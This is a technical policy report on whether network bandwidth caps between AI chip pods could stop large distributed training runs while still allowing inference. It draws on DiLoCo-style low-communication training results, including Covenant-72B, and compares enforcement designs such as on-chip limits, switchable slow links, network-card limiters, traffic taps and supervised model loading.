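Other groups soon repeated the original DiLoCo result on larger models. OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version from 2024, reached 1.1 billion parameters. INTELLECT-1 followed later that year, with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 nodes of eight H100s each. Its nodes trained for 38 minutes (100 steps) between exchanges of updates, and each exchange took more than eight minutes, so the chips were computing only 82% of the time.

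Covenant-72B is much larger. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In March 2026 they described it as the largest run of its kind. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join over the internet, and at least 70 participants joined at some point. In each round, participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then uploaded their updates to ordinary cloud storage and downloaded the others. A validator tested whether each update improved the model and chose up to 20 per round, about 17 on average.

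The reported exchange took 70 seconds per round, which left the chips computing about 94% of the time. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds, because uploading the roughly 2 GB compressed update for 72 billion parameters at 110 Mbit/s would take 143 seconds, even before the downloads. Links eight times as fast would roughly match the reported time, so the stated speeds may be in bytes rather than bits. The volume of data is more certain than the speed. In a full round of about 21 minutes, each participant sent 2 GB and received up to 37 GB, which averages 1.6 MB/s out and up to 30 MB/s in.

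| Run | Parameters | Workers | Steps between exchanges | Approximate FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 2.5 × 10^20 | Perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 1.9 × 10^21 | Same loss as conventional training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 3 × 10^22 | Text average 69.8, against 70.1 |
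| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | 6 × 10^22 | No matched comparison |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 4.8 × 10^23 | No matched comparison |

The quality of Covenant-72B is harder to judge than that of the smaller models, because nobody trained a comparison model on the same data by conventional methods. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1, slightly ahead of both. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6, against 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B and 82.9 for K2. Both had trained on more text, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B could use better data. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored 63.9 on school mathematics problems, against 79.0 for K2. These results show that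 the method can produce a working model of this size, but not how much quality was lost because of the slow links.

Training over the internet doesn't guarantee a capable model. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained this way but with a different compression method, scored 24.2 on MMLU after 1.2 trillion tokens, while random guessing would score about 25.

### The cost of longer gaps and more workers

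Increasing H reduces traffic in direct proportion, but the copies drift further apart between exchanges, so averaging their changes gives a less useful update. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that going from H = 50 to H = 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by only 2.9%, but the model was tiny. In the largest public run, Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps, a shorter interval than in the Llama example. They said that INTELLECT-1's interval of 100 had reduced its performance.

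Some evidence suggests that the penalty shrinks as models grow. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, models trained with H = 100 did slightly worse than conventionally trained ones at the smallest sizes, but their loss fell faster as model size increased from 35 million to four billion parameters. The Decoupled DiLoCo team reports a similar pattern up to nine billion parameters and argues that the method suits the largest runs best. The trend might continue at hundreds of billions of parameters, but no published experiment has compared the method with conventional training at that scale.

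Adding workers is probably the harder problem. A developer facing a 128-chip pod limit would have to combine many pods for a frontier-scale run. The 2023 paper tested different numbers of workers, training each worker for the same number of steps. Increasing the number from one to eight reduced perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, but increasing it from eight to 64 reduced perplexity only to 14.96, despite using eight times as much computation and text. Averaging over more workers has much the same effect as making the batch too large, so most of the extra computation did little to improve the model.

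Later runs have used modest numbers of workers. Covenant-72B accepted at most 20 updates per round, and the main Decoupled DiLoCo experiments used eight workers. Training Llama 3.1 405B at its original pace would take 128 workers. With H = 100, each round would average updates computed from 1.7 billion tokens, about eight times as many as in a typical Covenant-72B round. In 2025 the Streaming DiLoCo team wrote that the most needed next step was to scale the number of workers efficiently.

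DiLoCo's extra memory use is a more manageable problem. Workers have to store the shared starting point and its momentum as well as their own copy, which takes 66% more memory, but most of this can sit in the server's ordinary memory. Large runs also need adjustment during training. Late in the training of Covenant-72B, the loss stopped falling, and the team had to reduce the size of the shared updates to make it fall again. Synchronisation also remains a burden for researchers who use these methods. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 follow-up tested on models of up to about a billion parameters, describes DiLoCo's exchange as still "bandwidth-heavy" and replaces part of it with approximate averaging.

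### How far this is from the frontier

Llama 3.1 405B used about 80 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 210 times Covenant-72B's computation. Covenant-72B's twenty participants used eight chips each, or 160 in total, while OpenAI has reported a pre-training job on 75,000 chips, about 470 times as many.

Training Covenant-72B took nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty draft. Participants joined over the internet and earned rewards for the computing power they contributed. A verifier enforcing that treaty would therefore have to assume that low-communication training works at the relevant scale, but a verifier can still reasonably say that nobody has publicly shown it working at the Californian threshold.

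That second position may not last. The training compute of the largest run over the internet grew about eightfold in roughly 15 months, from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B. At the same pace, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three years. Two runs are a weak basis for a forecast, and the projects' size probably reflects their budgets more than any limit of the method. A company or government with tens of thousands of chips could attempt a much larger run now, though it would risk a lower-quality model, a risk it could avoid by using a fast network.

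### What remains of the gap

On a pessimistic reading, this research removes the premise of bandwidth limits. The proposal depended on training needing over a million times as much traffic as inference, and five years ago a factor of ten thousand would not have needed close examination. The savings from communicating less often and from better compression multiply, so moderate progress on both has a large combined effect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement would train covertly, and that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Such a state might also accept more waste than any company would.

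On the optimistic reading, the gap has narrowed but is still wide. The formula gives the following rates for the 128-chip Llama pod, compared with the 85 KB/s it would need to read prompts.

| Settings | Average sent per pod | Multiple of prompt reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step | 131 GB/s | 1.5 million |
| Streaming DiLoCo: H = 100, 4-bit numbers | 330 MB/s | 3,900 |
| Covenant-72B: H = 30, sparse 2-bit numbers | 60 MB/s | 700 |
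| H = 100, 100-fold compression | 13 MB/s | 150 |

Even the last row leaves a factor of 150, and the settings already used to train a 72-billion-parameter model leave a factor of 700. A cap in that range would still let the pod serve text. It would also push a developer towards longer intervals and heavier compression than anyone has tried at scale, on top of the waste from using many workers.

The optimistic reading fits the public experiments better, at least for thresholds near the frontier, but it relies on the inference figure from Meta's 2024 hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a node of 72 newer chips running DeepSeek-R1 exchanges 1.4 MB/s of text. Dividing their training figure by the same 10,000 gives about 13 MB/s, less than ten times as much. The true gap should be somewhat larger because they use a fixed ten-second step. Still, if a regulator sets a cap for modern inference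 hardware, the gap between inference and training traffic may be only one or two orders of magnitude, compared with six in the original calculation.

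## How high a limit could be set

A regulator has to choose how many chips to put in a pod and how much data each pod may exchange with the outside per second. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart choose values that let inference run freely but make a large training run take about 100 times longer. They present these values as an illustration. Setting a real limit would require help from AI developers, because there is little public data on large inference clusters.

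### Choosing the pod size

A pod must be large enough to serve a model efficiently. Around ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but larger groups get more work out of each chip. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 H100s, enough for one training copy of Llama 3.1 405B.

Some companies already serve models from larger groups. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses groups of 32 chips to read prompts and groups of 144 to write answers, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) modelled a similar system with 144 chips arranged as four groups of 36, two of 72 or one of 144. It found that writing was faster in larger groups, which can pool more users' requests. Reading generally worked better in smaller groups, because long prompts already keep the chips busy and a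 larger group spends more time exchanging data.

A 128-chip pod is too small for DeepSeek's writing group. The reading group also has to pass its intermediate results to the writing group, so the two would need either a shared pod of at least 176 chips or an exemption.

The upper bound on pod size depends on what a pod could train alone. At 40% of peak speed, about 790 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, and about 79 can perform 10^24. With chips twice as fast, both numbers would halve. A regulator who wanted to keep every pod below 10^25 FLOP a year could allow DeepSeek's arrangement, but one enforcing the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 could not.

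### The 1 Mbit/s calculation

For the second number, Scher and Thiergart started from the training run they wanted to prevent, the low-communication Llama run with updates 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller than usual. Each pod in that run sends 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or about 13 MB/s. They suggested a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s) in each direction, which is below that rate but above the 85 KB/s a pod needs to read prompts.

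The cap leaves inference nearly 50% more bandwidth than it needs. Sending 8.1 GB during training takes 18 hours instead of about ten minutes, which makes the run about 105 times slower. A 67-day run would take 19 years.

Both hundredfold savings were rough guesses. The evidence for less frequent updates came mainly from models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The evidence for compression came from CocktailSGD, which shrank gradients 117-fold, but only in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Lidin and colleagues' settings for Covenant-72B reduce traffic about 2,200-fold, so the assumed 10,000-fold reduction still exceeds that of the largest public run.

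A hundredfold slowdown is also close to the most that any cap could achieve in this example. A single pod working alone needs no links to other pods and would take 128 times as long to finish the run, so no cap can slow the run by more than the number of pods. A cluster of 75,000 chips has almost 590 such pods, and after a hundredfold slowdown its owner would still have the equivalent of 750 well-connected chips. The slowdown a regulator needs therefore depends on the size of the cluster as well as the compute threshold.

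The calculation assumes that the developer keeps exchanging updates every 100 steps. The developer could instead let each pod train for 18 hours while sending its previous update. The chips would stay busy, so the run would take no longer. But the pods would exchange updates only about every 10,500 steps, fewer than 90 times in the whole run. This interval is about ten times the 1,000 steps tried on a tiny model in the original DiLoCo experiments. Nobody has shown that a large model would learn well this way. So the cap may produce a worse model rather than a slower run, and how much worse the model would be is unknown.

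Most experiments on low-bandwidth training have used links much faster than the proposed cap. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each copy of a model exchanges sparse updates with only a few others. With this method, models of 134 million and 551 million parameters trained almost as quickly at 1 Gbit/s as at 10 Gbit/s, but 1 Gbit/s is still 1,000 times the cap.

### Loading a model

A cap of 125 KB/s would make a data centre unusable if it applied all the time. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so loading it into a pod would take 75 days. At 1 MB/s it would still take more than nine days. Loading the model over a 400 Gbit/s link takes about 16 seconds.

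Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, through a switch that inspectors can check. A single 16-second opening lets through 810 GB, compared with the 21.6 GB a pod can send in 48 hours under the 125 KB/s cap. Averaged over the 48 hours, the 810 GB amounts to 4.7 MB/s, more than a third of the training traffic the cap is meant to stop.

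The long wait between openings limits how much they would help a cheating developer, since pods that exchanged complete updates only during openings would do so about every 28,000 steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model, unlike training, is a one-way transfer. A regulator could therefore reduce the risk further by allowing fast traffic only into the pod, so that outgoing updates would still have to pass through the slow link. Inbound openings would still help a cheating developer somewhat, because each pod could receive the combined model quickly and at full precision.

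### Splitting a model between pods

Scher and Thiergart also checked the cap against pipeline parallelism. They used their chain of 128 pods, which trains a much deeper model than Llama, and assumed only 5,000 activations per token. At 16 bits each, these take up 10,000 bytes, so 125 KB/s allows 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, the chain would process only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than Meta's cluster did.

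That comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because each token in the deeper model needs far more arithmetic. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the chain could process only about 21,000 tokens per second. With compression, the cap would reduce this to 1,250, a slowdown of about 17-fold, well short of the hundredfold aim. But at that rate, training on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would still take almost 400 years.

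*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the allowance for compression. It reports compressing activations 128-fold without significantly slowing the model's learning. Activations are harder to compress than gradients because errors build up from layer to layer. In the paper's design, a small encoder at the end of one pipeline stage compresses the activations before they cross the link, and a decoder at the start of the next stage decompresses them. Both are trained as part of the model.

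Even with 128-fold compression, Llama would train more slowly if it were split between pods. If the developer arranged the 128 pods in eight chains of 16, each chain could process about 490 tokens per second under the cap, or 3,900 across all eight, even before the chains exchanged gradients. One pod training the whole model would process 21,000 tokens per second. At this cap, splitting a model between pods makes sense only if it is too big to train inside one.

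### Other proposed values

A later proposal would limit each server rack to about 100 KB/s, a figure it compares with Google's average traffic. It assumes that Google handles 480 trillion text tokens a month and had computing power equivalent to roughly 3 million H100s in late 2025. That is about 185 million tokens per second across the company, or 62 per H100-equivalent. A rack equivalent to 100 H100s would therefore average 6,200 tokens per second, or 13 KB/s at 17 bits per token. The proposed cap is seven or eight times that average. Some of the margin is necessary because the average includes chips that are idle or training models, so racks that serve customers must carry more than 13 KB/s.

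In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggested a default limit of 1 to 10 Mbit/s between nodes. They also said a hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) would stop the training runs in their test from finishing in a reasonable time. They would let operators with unusual needs negotiate a different limit.

The table applies each value to the 128-chip Llama pod, with the low-communication training that needs 13 MB/s.

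| Proposed cap | Unit it was meant for | Slowdown for the Llama pod |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | Rack equivalent to about 100 H100s | 130-fold |
| 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) | Pod of 128 H100s | 105-fold |
| 1 MB/s | Two-chip test node | 13-fold |
| 10 Mbit/s (1.25 MB/s) | Node | 10-fold |

A bandwidth limit means little unless the rule also sets how many chips share it. The first two proposals are nearly the same, at about 1 KB/s per chip. The values from 2026 experiments look much looser, but they apply per node, which can be anything from two chips to a rack of 72. A limit around every eight-chip server would also break up DeepSeek's writing groups, which span 18 servers.

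Even the looser limits may be too tight for the newest inference systems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for a 72-chip node serving DeepSeek-R1, which is 11 times the 2024 cap and above the top of their own default range.

### How the assumptions move the limit

The cap has to be higher than inference traffic. To slow training a hundredfold, it also has to be no more than a hundredth of training traffic. For the Llama pod, the lower bound is 85 KB/s. The upper bound depends on how well low-communication training works.

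| Training method | Traffic per pod | Highest cap for a hundredfold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step | 131 GB/s | 1.3 GB/s |
| Update every 100 steps, 4-bit numbers | 330 MB/s | 3.3 MB/s |
| Covenant-72B settings | 60 MB/s | 600 KB/s |
| Update every 100 steps, 100-fold compression | 13 MB/s | 130 KB/s |
| Update every 500 steps, 100-fold compression | 2.6 MB/s | 26 KB/s |

In the last row, the highest acceptable cap is below the 85 KB/s that inference needs, so no setting meets both aims. The two values are equal when training traffic is about 15,000 times lower than the original 131 GB/s, only 1.5 times the reduction Scher and Thiergart assumed. Their cap is close to the edge of what their own criterion allows.

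Compressing the text below 17 bits per token would create more room. Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit is achievable, but that seems optimistic for prompts that people write. A language model can compress text to roughly the size implied by its loss, and the loss of 2.45 that Streaming DiLoCo reached with a billion-parameter model corresponds to about 3.5 bits per token. Larger models should do better, though they need more computation. Even 3.5 bits per token would cut the bandwidth the Llama pod needs to about 18 KB/s, low enough for a cap of 26 KB/s.

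Higher inference throughput, however, requires more bandwidth. DeepSeek's reading groups process up to 9,213 tokens per second on each chip, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. At 17 bits per token, 32 chips need 626 KB/s, five times the 2024 cap. More than half of those tokens match text the system has already processed and stored, but the full prompts still have to be sent to the chips. The writing groups send about 566 KB/s. At 3.5 bits per token, both figures would be close to the cap of 125 KB/s.

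Scher and Thiergart propose smaller pods for operators who want higher throughput. But at the rate Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, a 125 KB/s cap could support only six chips, and it would be hard to serve DeepSeek-R1 efficiently from so few.

Larger models make the regulator's job easier if they use all their parameters on every token. Doubling the parameters roughly halves the number of tokens a pod can read per second, so inference traffic falls to about 43 KB/s while training traffic stays about the same. However, larger models take longer to load. A trillion-parameter model would take 185 days at the cap, or half that if it used 8-bit numbers.

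Separate caps on incoming and outgoing traffic would also help. The Llama pod needs only 17 KB/s to send answers, while training needs substantial traffic in both directions. With an outgoing cap of 25 KB/s, sending the compressed 8.1 GB update would take almost four days instead of 18 hours. Pods that mainly write long answers could have a higher outgoing cap and a lower incoming one.

### Revising the limit

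The limit may have to change as chips and training methods improve. If inference speed rises in proportion to the chips' arithmetic speed, a pod of Nvidia B200s will need more than 170 KB/s to read prompts, so a regulator would have to raise the 125 KB/s cap or shrink the pod. If developers learn to train well with fewer data exchanges, the regulator would have to lower the cap. Setting the limit per unit of computing power would account for faster chips but not for better training methods.

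*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning from Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now use a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That reduction would defeat a cap designed only to stop ordinary gradient exchange, but it would not by itself defeat the 1 Mbit/s proposal, which already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction.

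O'Gara and colleagues recommend flexible mechanisms because changes in how developers train and run models may alter which measurements matter. Inspectors can replace or adjust network equipment fairly easily, since the chips don't have to be redesigned. But Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a country leaving an agreement could remove the limit just as easily.

If the cap is too low, customers wait longer for answers and expensive chips sit idle. Image generation could be affected first, since it produced bursts of around 700 KB/s in the 2026 prototype. Operators would soon ask for exemptions, and each exemption would give a dishonest operator more bandwidth to misuse.

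With a cap of 10 Mbit/s, the 67-day Llama run would take a little under two years, which a determined government might accept. At 100 Mbit/s, it would take only a few days longer than with unlimited bandwidth. Legitimate users would have no reason to complain about a cap that is too high, so most of the pressure on a regulator would be to raise it. To know when to lower it, the regulator would have to test new low-communication methods itself, at the bandwidths it allows and on models large enough to matter.

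## How a limit would be installed and inspected

A cap is useful only if equipment enforces it and the verifier has good reason to believe the equipment is working. Proposed designs range from chips with permanently restricted links to software that the operator runs and reports on. They differ mainly in how soon anyone could use them and whom the verifier must trust.

### Limits built into the chips

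In the fixed set that Kulp and colleagues proposed, the manufacturer decides before the sale which chips can communicate quickly with one another. In principle, nobody has to install or inspect anything in the data centre, and the verifier learns nothing about the operator's work. The verifier relies on the manufacturer's records and on the chips working as designed.

This suits export control, because the exporting government often has no inspectors at the buyer's site. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a licence exception in the US rules of the time that let each firm in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, with no limit for the country as a whole. A smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars, and ten shell companies could obtain 17,000 chips, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the chips came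 in fixed pods of 128, the smuggler would have about 130 pods that could barely communicate with one another.

Each chip would need some way to identify the others in its set, most likely a secret key stored in the hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider such keys for a different purpose, proving where a chip is. They call protecting the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. A fixed set would probably have the same weakness, and the buyer would have years of private access to the hardware in which to extract a key.

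Repairs would also be awkward, because a replacement for a broken chip wouldn't belong to the set. Somebody would need to be able to add it, and could then enlarge the set in the same way. The scheme also leaves out every chip already in use, so it would take years to cover most of the world's computing power.

O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable version that lets an authority change how many chips may connect. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) shows how an authority might control chips after they are sold, using a design that disables a chip unless its owner has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Existing chips could support this within a year through an update to their built-in software, provided they have certain fairly common security features. The design controls the whole chip rather than its links, but a licence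 could presumably also set how many other chips the licensed chip may connect to.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding more elaborate controls to accelerators. Scher and Thiergart describe the general approach, in which a secure processor beside the chip can control which other chips it communicates with, and an enclosure may destroy the chip if somebody tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both sides would have to trust the secure processor, which is difficult when they are rival states.

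According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, built-in controls attract interest partly because, without export controls, keeping AI away from malicious users could require an intrusive surveillance regime. But a built-in control has to withstand any tampering the owner does in private, whereas inspectors can watch equipment in a data centre.

### Slow cables and visible switches

Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network so that it would work with existing hardware. The simplest version is to replace the fast cables between pods with slow ones. Manufacturers would have to make special cables or adapters for this, because ordinary Ethernet cables typically carry at least 1 Gbit/s, a thousand times the proposed 1 Mbit/s cap.

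Inspectors would also have to check the transceivers at each end of a fibre link. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that copper is practical only over short distances inside a rack, up to about 3 to 5 metres, so longer links use optical fibre. The speed of a fibre link depends largely on its transceivers, which convert between electrical signals and light. Someone could therefore make a slow link fast again by replacing the transceivers and leaving the fibre in place.

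Loading a large model over a permanently slow link would take months, so Scher and Thiergart's main design is a network unit with a physical switch that sets the link to either about 1 Mbit/s or the standard 400 Gbit/s. Security cameras monitor the units, and inspectors visit at random to check the switches and look for changes to the cabling. The operator has to let outsiders and their cameras into the building so that the verifier can see which setting each pod uses.

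The time between checks has to be much shorter than the training run they are meant to catch. At 40% of peak speed, 75,000 H100s with fast links would take about nine hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, four days to reach 10^25 and 39 days to reach 10^26. Monthly visits would be too rare to enforce either of the two lower thresholds, so enforcement would depend mostly on the cameras. Under the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an overnight camera failure could be long enough for a run to reach the limit.

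Scher and Thiergart also want to monitor the supply chain, so that nobody can deliver a fast cable disguised as an approved slow one. Inspectors could supplement this by testing the bandwidth of random units in a laboratory. A switch that physically disconnects the fast line would be easier to check than one that selects the speed in software, because hidden code could not reconnect the line.

The limiter's position in the data centre also matters. When a company streams an answer to a customer, its software wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). The 128-chip Llama pod writes about 8,000 tokens per second, so the formatting alone would take almost 13 times the 1 Mbit/s cap. The operator would have to send only bare tokens across the slow link and add the formatting outside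 the pod.

AI data centres have no standard layout. Cankaya notes that some keep the networks for computation, storage and outside traffic physically separate, while others merge some of them. Inspectors would therefore need a cabling plan for each site and a limiter on every declared route into a pod. Whatever equipment they choose, they would also have to rule out undeclared channels.

### Limiters and counters in the servers

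Many servers can hold a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor. The card can slow traffic without changing the AI chips or the program they are running. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo built a prototype that uses these cards to limit bandwidth for each tray, a server unit that slides into a rack. They see the prototype's success as further evidence that interconnect limits are viable.

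A working prototype shows that existing network cards can enforce a bandwidth cap when the operator cooperates. Security against a dishonest operator depends on who controls the card's software. An operator that can change the settings can remove the cap between inspections. The verifier could instead hold the key that authorises changes, but the operator's traffic would then pass through a processor the verifier controls. Encryption could hide the contents of the traffic from that processor, but the verifier could still interrupt the service.

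The card also limits only the traffic that passes through it. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, NVLink connects the chips through separate switches, so all 72 could still be used together for training even if the network card in each tray were capped. A verifier who counted each tray as a pod would greatly underestimate the size of the training run the hardware could support.

Operators have their own reason to restrict outgoing traffic. The weights of a frontier model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a slow connection makes them harder to steal. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic uses such limits for security. These limits usually apply at the boundary of a whole data centre, so they would not stop pods inside it from training together. Preventing theft may also require a slower speed than discouraging training does. Scher and Thiergart observe that a ten-hour transfer might be slow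 enough to discourage training, but a thief would wait that long for a complete model.

Software counters are the quickest option. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the verifier supply a small monitoring program, which the operator installs on every node. The program reads the network card's counters and sends the readings to a database, which the verifier checks through a live dashboard or periodic reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks without buying equipment.

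The operator then has to attest that the program covers every link between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings. In the weakest version, the verifier takes the operator's word for both. In a stronger version, a security chip or a protected area of the processor signs the readings cryptographically. The signature could show that the approved program produced the readings, but it can't show whether the program left out a network card, so somebody would still have to inspect the cabling.

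Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that companies could start with voluntary reports and that regulators could later require outside verification. Voluntary reporting seems a sensible use for software counters, because companies would get inexpensive practice in measuring their traffic and the readings would help regulators set a realistic cap.

### Recording traffic with network taps

A bandwidth limit cannot show which model a pod is running, because an operator could serve a prohibited model as easily as a permitted one over a slow link. Network taps address this by copying the traffic so that a verifier can later check what the chips were doing.

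Cankaya describes a procedure in which the operator first declares how it uses its chips. Taps then record the time each message passes, its addressing information and a hash of its contents. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can practically recover the data from it alone. The verifier receives only this record, and the operator keeps the contents.

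Later, the verifier picks some of the recorded messages and requires the operator to produce the originals. If they match the hashes, a separate cluster can run the declared model on the same prompts and compare its answers with the recorded ones. A mismatch might mean the operator used a different model, but it might also be innocent, because AI software doesn't always give exactly the same output twice. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that precise replay is difficult.

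The cost of taps depends on where they are. Connections between the data centre and the outside world carry relatively little traffic, and Cankaya estimates that tapping them would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Optical taps on the network between chips would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion site, that means less than $1 million for the external taps or $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. Even at that price, the internal taps would probably have to start small and record random samples, because the traffic between chips is too heavy to capture in full.

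Optical links are comparatively easy to tap because a passive splitter can divert part of the light and let the rest continue. Tapping copper links requires active electronics to read and reproduce the signal. Cankaya expects this to be costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. It would also need cooperation from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips. NVLink connections inside a rack often use copper, so the shortest links between AI chips may be the hardest to monitor.

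The technology is fairly mature. Stock exchanges, including Germany's, already use specialised chips to record and timestamp traffic, and Cankaya says similar devices can handle links of 800 Gbit/s or more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list physical tap prototypes by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could take a few months to build a demonstration of their gateway device for the edge of a data centre. Securing thousands of units against a hostile state would be a much larger project.

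Confidentiality is harder to protect than with a bandwidth limit. In the gateway's usual position, the device handles customers' prompts and the model's answers after the data centre has decrypted them, so an operator would worry that the verifier's hardware might leak them. Cankaya and colleagues address this by adding an optical splitter to the line that carries hashes to the verifier, which lets the operator copy everything the verifier receives and check that it contains only the correct hashes. Each side relies on its own processors, and the two sides need to agree only on simple optical parts that both can inspect.

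That removes a serious obstacle, because hidden alterations to a chip are very hard to find. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. But the gateway only collects samples, which still have to go to a facility that can read the data and run the model without revealing either to the verifier. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a scheme combining special verification hardware with a mutually verified data centre appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

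Unlike a bandwidth limit, taps at the edge of a data centre are not meant to prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues say that their gateway makes it difficult to get the results of secret work out of the cluster but does not directly stop the work. An operator could still train a forbidden model, keep it in the building, and use it immediately if it later abandoned the agreement. Under an effective bandwidth limit, the operator would still have to train the model at that point.

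The two methods could work well together. A cap of 125 KB/s in each direction limits a pod to about 11 GB a day each way, apart from model loading. That is little enough to record in full, so a verifier could check samples from any period to see which model produced the answers.

### Supervised loading and licensed training

Whenever a fast link is opened to load a model, the operator could use it to move something else. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a server that the verifier trusts. The operator sends the weights to this server, which checks that they are allowed before passing them to the pod. At about 16 seconds per load, one server could load Llama 3.1 405B onto the nearly 590 pods of a 75,000-chip cluster, one after another, in less than three hours, so the check need not cause much delay.

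The operator may object to giving the verifier's server access to its model weights, which are its most valuable secret. The server could compare the model's hash with the one from the last load to check whether the model has changed. An identical file contains no new updates, so loading it again can't help pods train together. A new version is harder to check, because the verifier can't tell from the weights how much computation went into producing them. Companies update their models often, and the verifier would need other evidence that each new version came from permitted training.

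Some clusters would need fast links all the time, because few proposals would ban every kind of training. A regulator could license these clusters separately and watch them more closely. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two months, so even a modest exemption would allow a training run above it.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to monitor such clusters that they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything the chips do, and the verifier checks parts of it, for example by re-running some of the work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. If most of a data centre sat behind bandwidth limits, the verifier could concentrate this resource-intensive checking on the licensed part.

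A licence also needs an enforceable end date. With the firmware design, the chips stop working when the licence expires. With network switches, somebody has to return the switches to the slow setting, and an operator halfway through a valuable training run would have a strong incentive to delay.

### How easily the limit comes off

Scher and Thiergart see some advantage in a limit that is easy to remove. Governments may be more willing to sign an agreement if they know they can leave it, and a regulator could restore the fast links if large training runs became safe. But they also note that a change in domestic priorities can end a commitment, as when the US withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If an agreement has to last for decades, they think it would need a more permanent restriction than one that depends on network equipment.

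A country that left the agreement with 75,000 H100s could exceed the European threshold about four days after restoring the links between them. Inspectors and cameras would probably alert the other parties, since the country would have to remove them or let them observe. Even so, the other parties might have less than a week to respond before the first large run finished.

A fixed set would delay such a country longer, because the country would have to defeat the protection in each chip or obtain new chips. But Scher and Thiergart point out that on-chip controls would also be hard to sustain over many years of open defiance, because a country could start building its own unregulated chips.

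A mistake in setting a permanent limit would last as long as the chips, even if everybody complied. A manufacturer that had built sets of 128 chips could not enlarge them by changing a cable to fit the 144-chip groups that DeepSeek uses to generate text. It also could not slow the links between sets if training methods improved.

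## What the 2026 prototype measured

The caps proposed so far come mostly from calculation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips in July 2026, working under Scher through a mentoring scheme, the Supervised Program in Alignment Research. They published their code, so others can repeat the tests.

### The cluster and the monitor

The cluster had two nodes on Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, an older chip with 80 GB of memory. One 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link joined the nodes, carrying up to 12.5 GB/s in each direction. Inside a node, the chips communicated at about 32 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. Training clusters normally use a version of the A100 with NVLink, which is roughly 20 times as fast as PCIe. The prototype's connections were therefore only about two and a half times as fast within nodes as between them, compared with nine times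 in Meta's Llama cluster.

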